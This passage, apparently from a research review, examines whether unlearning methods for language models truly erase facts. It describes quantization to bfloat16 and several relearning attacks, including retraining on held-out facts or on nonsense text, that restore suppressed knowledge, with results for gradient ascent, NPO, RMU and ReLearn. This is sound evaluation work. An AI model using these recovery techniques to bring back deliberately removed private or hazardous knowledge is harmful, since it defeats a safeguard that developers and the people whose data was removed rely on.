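A model can sometimes answer an inference question correctly even after losing the fact being tested. One example in *GONE* tests whether a model has forgotten that Einstein won a Nobel Prize by asking which physicist who developed relativity won one. A model could answer "Einstein" without knowing anything about the prize. A model may also work out an erased fact from other facts that it is supposed to keep. A correct answer then shows that the developer hasn't prevented disclosure, but it doesn't show that the original fact survived.

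### Lower numerical precision

Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this can undo unlearning that depends on very small changes. Two common formats, float16 and bfloat16, use 16 bits per number, but bfloat16 uses fewer of them for precision. If training changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.501, float16 can represent the difference, while bfloat16 rounds the new value back to 0.500.

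Xu and colleagues converted their unlearned models from float16 to bfloat16 and measured forgetting on KnowUnDo again. Forgetting fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, but rose by 1.4% for ReLearn. The gradient ascent and NPO models still produced mostly unreadable text, but some private facts reappeared in it.

This result favors training on vague answers, because it suggests that ReLearn's effect doesn't depend on tiny adjustments to the weights. But the suppressed models also started with higher forgetting rates, which left more room for a drop. If the starting rates were those in the main results, gradient ascent's rate fell from 1.00 to about 0.90 and NPO's from 0.99 to about 0.81, while ReLearn's rose from 0.88 to about 0.89. Gradient ascent therefore still scored about the same as ReLearn on forgetting, though mainly because its model produced gibberish.

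The result also doesn't show whether the old knowledge was erased or only overridden by the substitute. A strong substitute would survive the rounding whether or not the model still stored the old fact.

### Further training

If further training on unrelated facts brings an old fact back, the fact must have been in the weights all along. But it is hard to make sure that the new training doesn't teach the fact again.

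Lynch and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about a tenth of the whole series. This brought its familiarity score close to that of the original Llama 2 before any such training. But the training text came from the same books as the test, so some of the improvement may have been new learning.

Deeb and Roger designed a cleaner test, which works as follows:

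1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of different historical events.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain it on the correct answers to four-fifths of the questions.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining the model on some of the facts should not restore the others if the unlearning had erased them, but it should if the model had only learned to avoid a certain kind of answer, because retraining would remove that habit for all the facts.

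Researchers tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and a form of substitution that trains the model on incorrect answers. They applied the methods to Llama 3 (8B) with settings that reduced its accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, whichever method was used.

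The 88% figure slightly exaggerates the recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that guessed every answer would score 25% and appear to have recovered 31% of the original score. But 88% is still far above what guessing could explain.

The result for false answers is harder to interpret. Training on them reduced accuracy less than the other methods did, so there was less to recover. The researchers also trained the model on every incorrect option for each question, so the correct option was the only one it hadn't seen in this training. Retraining could have taught the model to choose the unfamiliar option, which would also work on the remaining questions. The experiment shows that this kind of substitution doesn't remove the information, but some of that information may have come from the false answers themselves. A test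 with one false answer per question, or with vague answers, would avoid most of this problem.

Deeb and Roger also compared knowledge from pretraining with invented birth years that the model had learned through fine-tuning. They conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. This matters for substitution because much of the favorable evidence for vague and false answers comes from two such tests, TOFU and KnowUnDo.

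*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that retraining can restore forgotten facts even when the new data has little in common with them. Its main experiments used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB to suppress the facts. After removing ten TOFU authors, the researchers retrained the models either on other facts about the same people or on similarly worded questions about different people. Retraining on the similarly worded questions brought back far more of the forgotten names and, with SCRUB, could restore them completely.

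In another experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn a biochemistry text. They then replaced the important terms in sentences from that text with unrelated words, so that an enzyme had a "basilican motif" and belonged to a family of "stalactites". After about 24 steps of training on this nonsense, the model answered questions about the original text almost as well as before the unlearning. There were only five questions, but the model could not have learned the answers from the nonsense, so this is strong evidence that gradient ascent had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

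Paraphrasing the questions before unlearning helped here too. With paraphrasing, the names no longer returned after 50 or more steps of gradient ascent. This comparison has a weakness, however, because gradient ascent without paraphrasing had badly damaged the model. The damaged model's word overlap with the correct answers on the retain set was 0.10, compared with 0.41 with paraphrasing.

The same paper tested refusal training, the closest it comes to substitution. Models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner than the suppressed models did, but recovered almost all the names within a few steps of retraining. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods like NPO generally hold up better against training on related material, while methods like RMU better resist unrelated fine-tuning.

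No 2026 study seems to have run this kind of retraining test on vague answers, averaged identities or substitute documents. I expect vague answers to be the easiest to undo, because their stock phrases resemble refusals and a model can learn when to use them without changing the underlying fact. False answers differ from one question to the next, so a model has to learn something specific for each. That might make them harder to undo, but the model could also just learn to give the new fact while still storing the old one.
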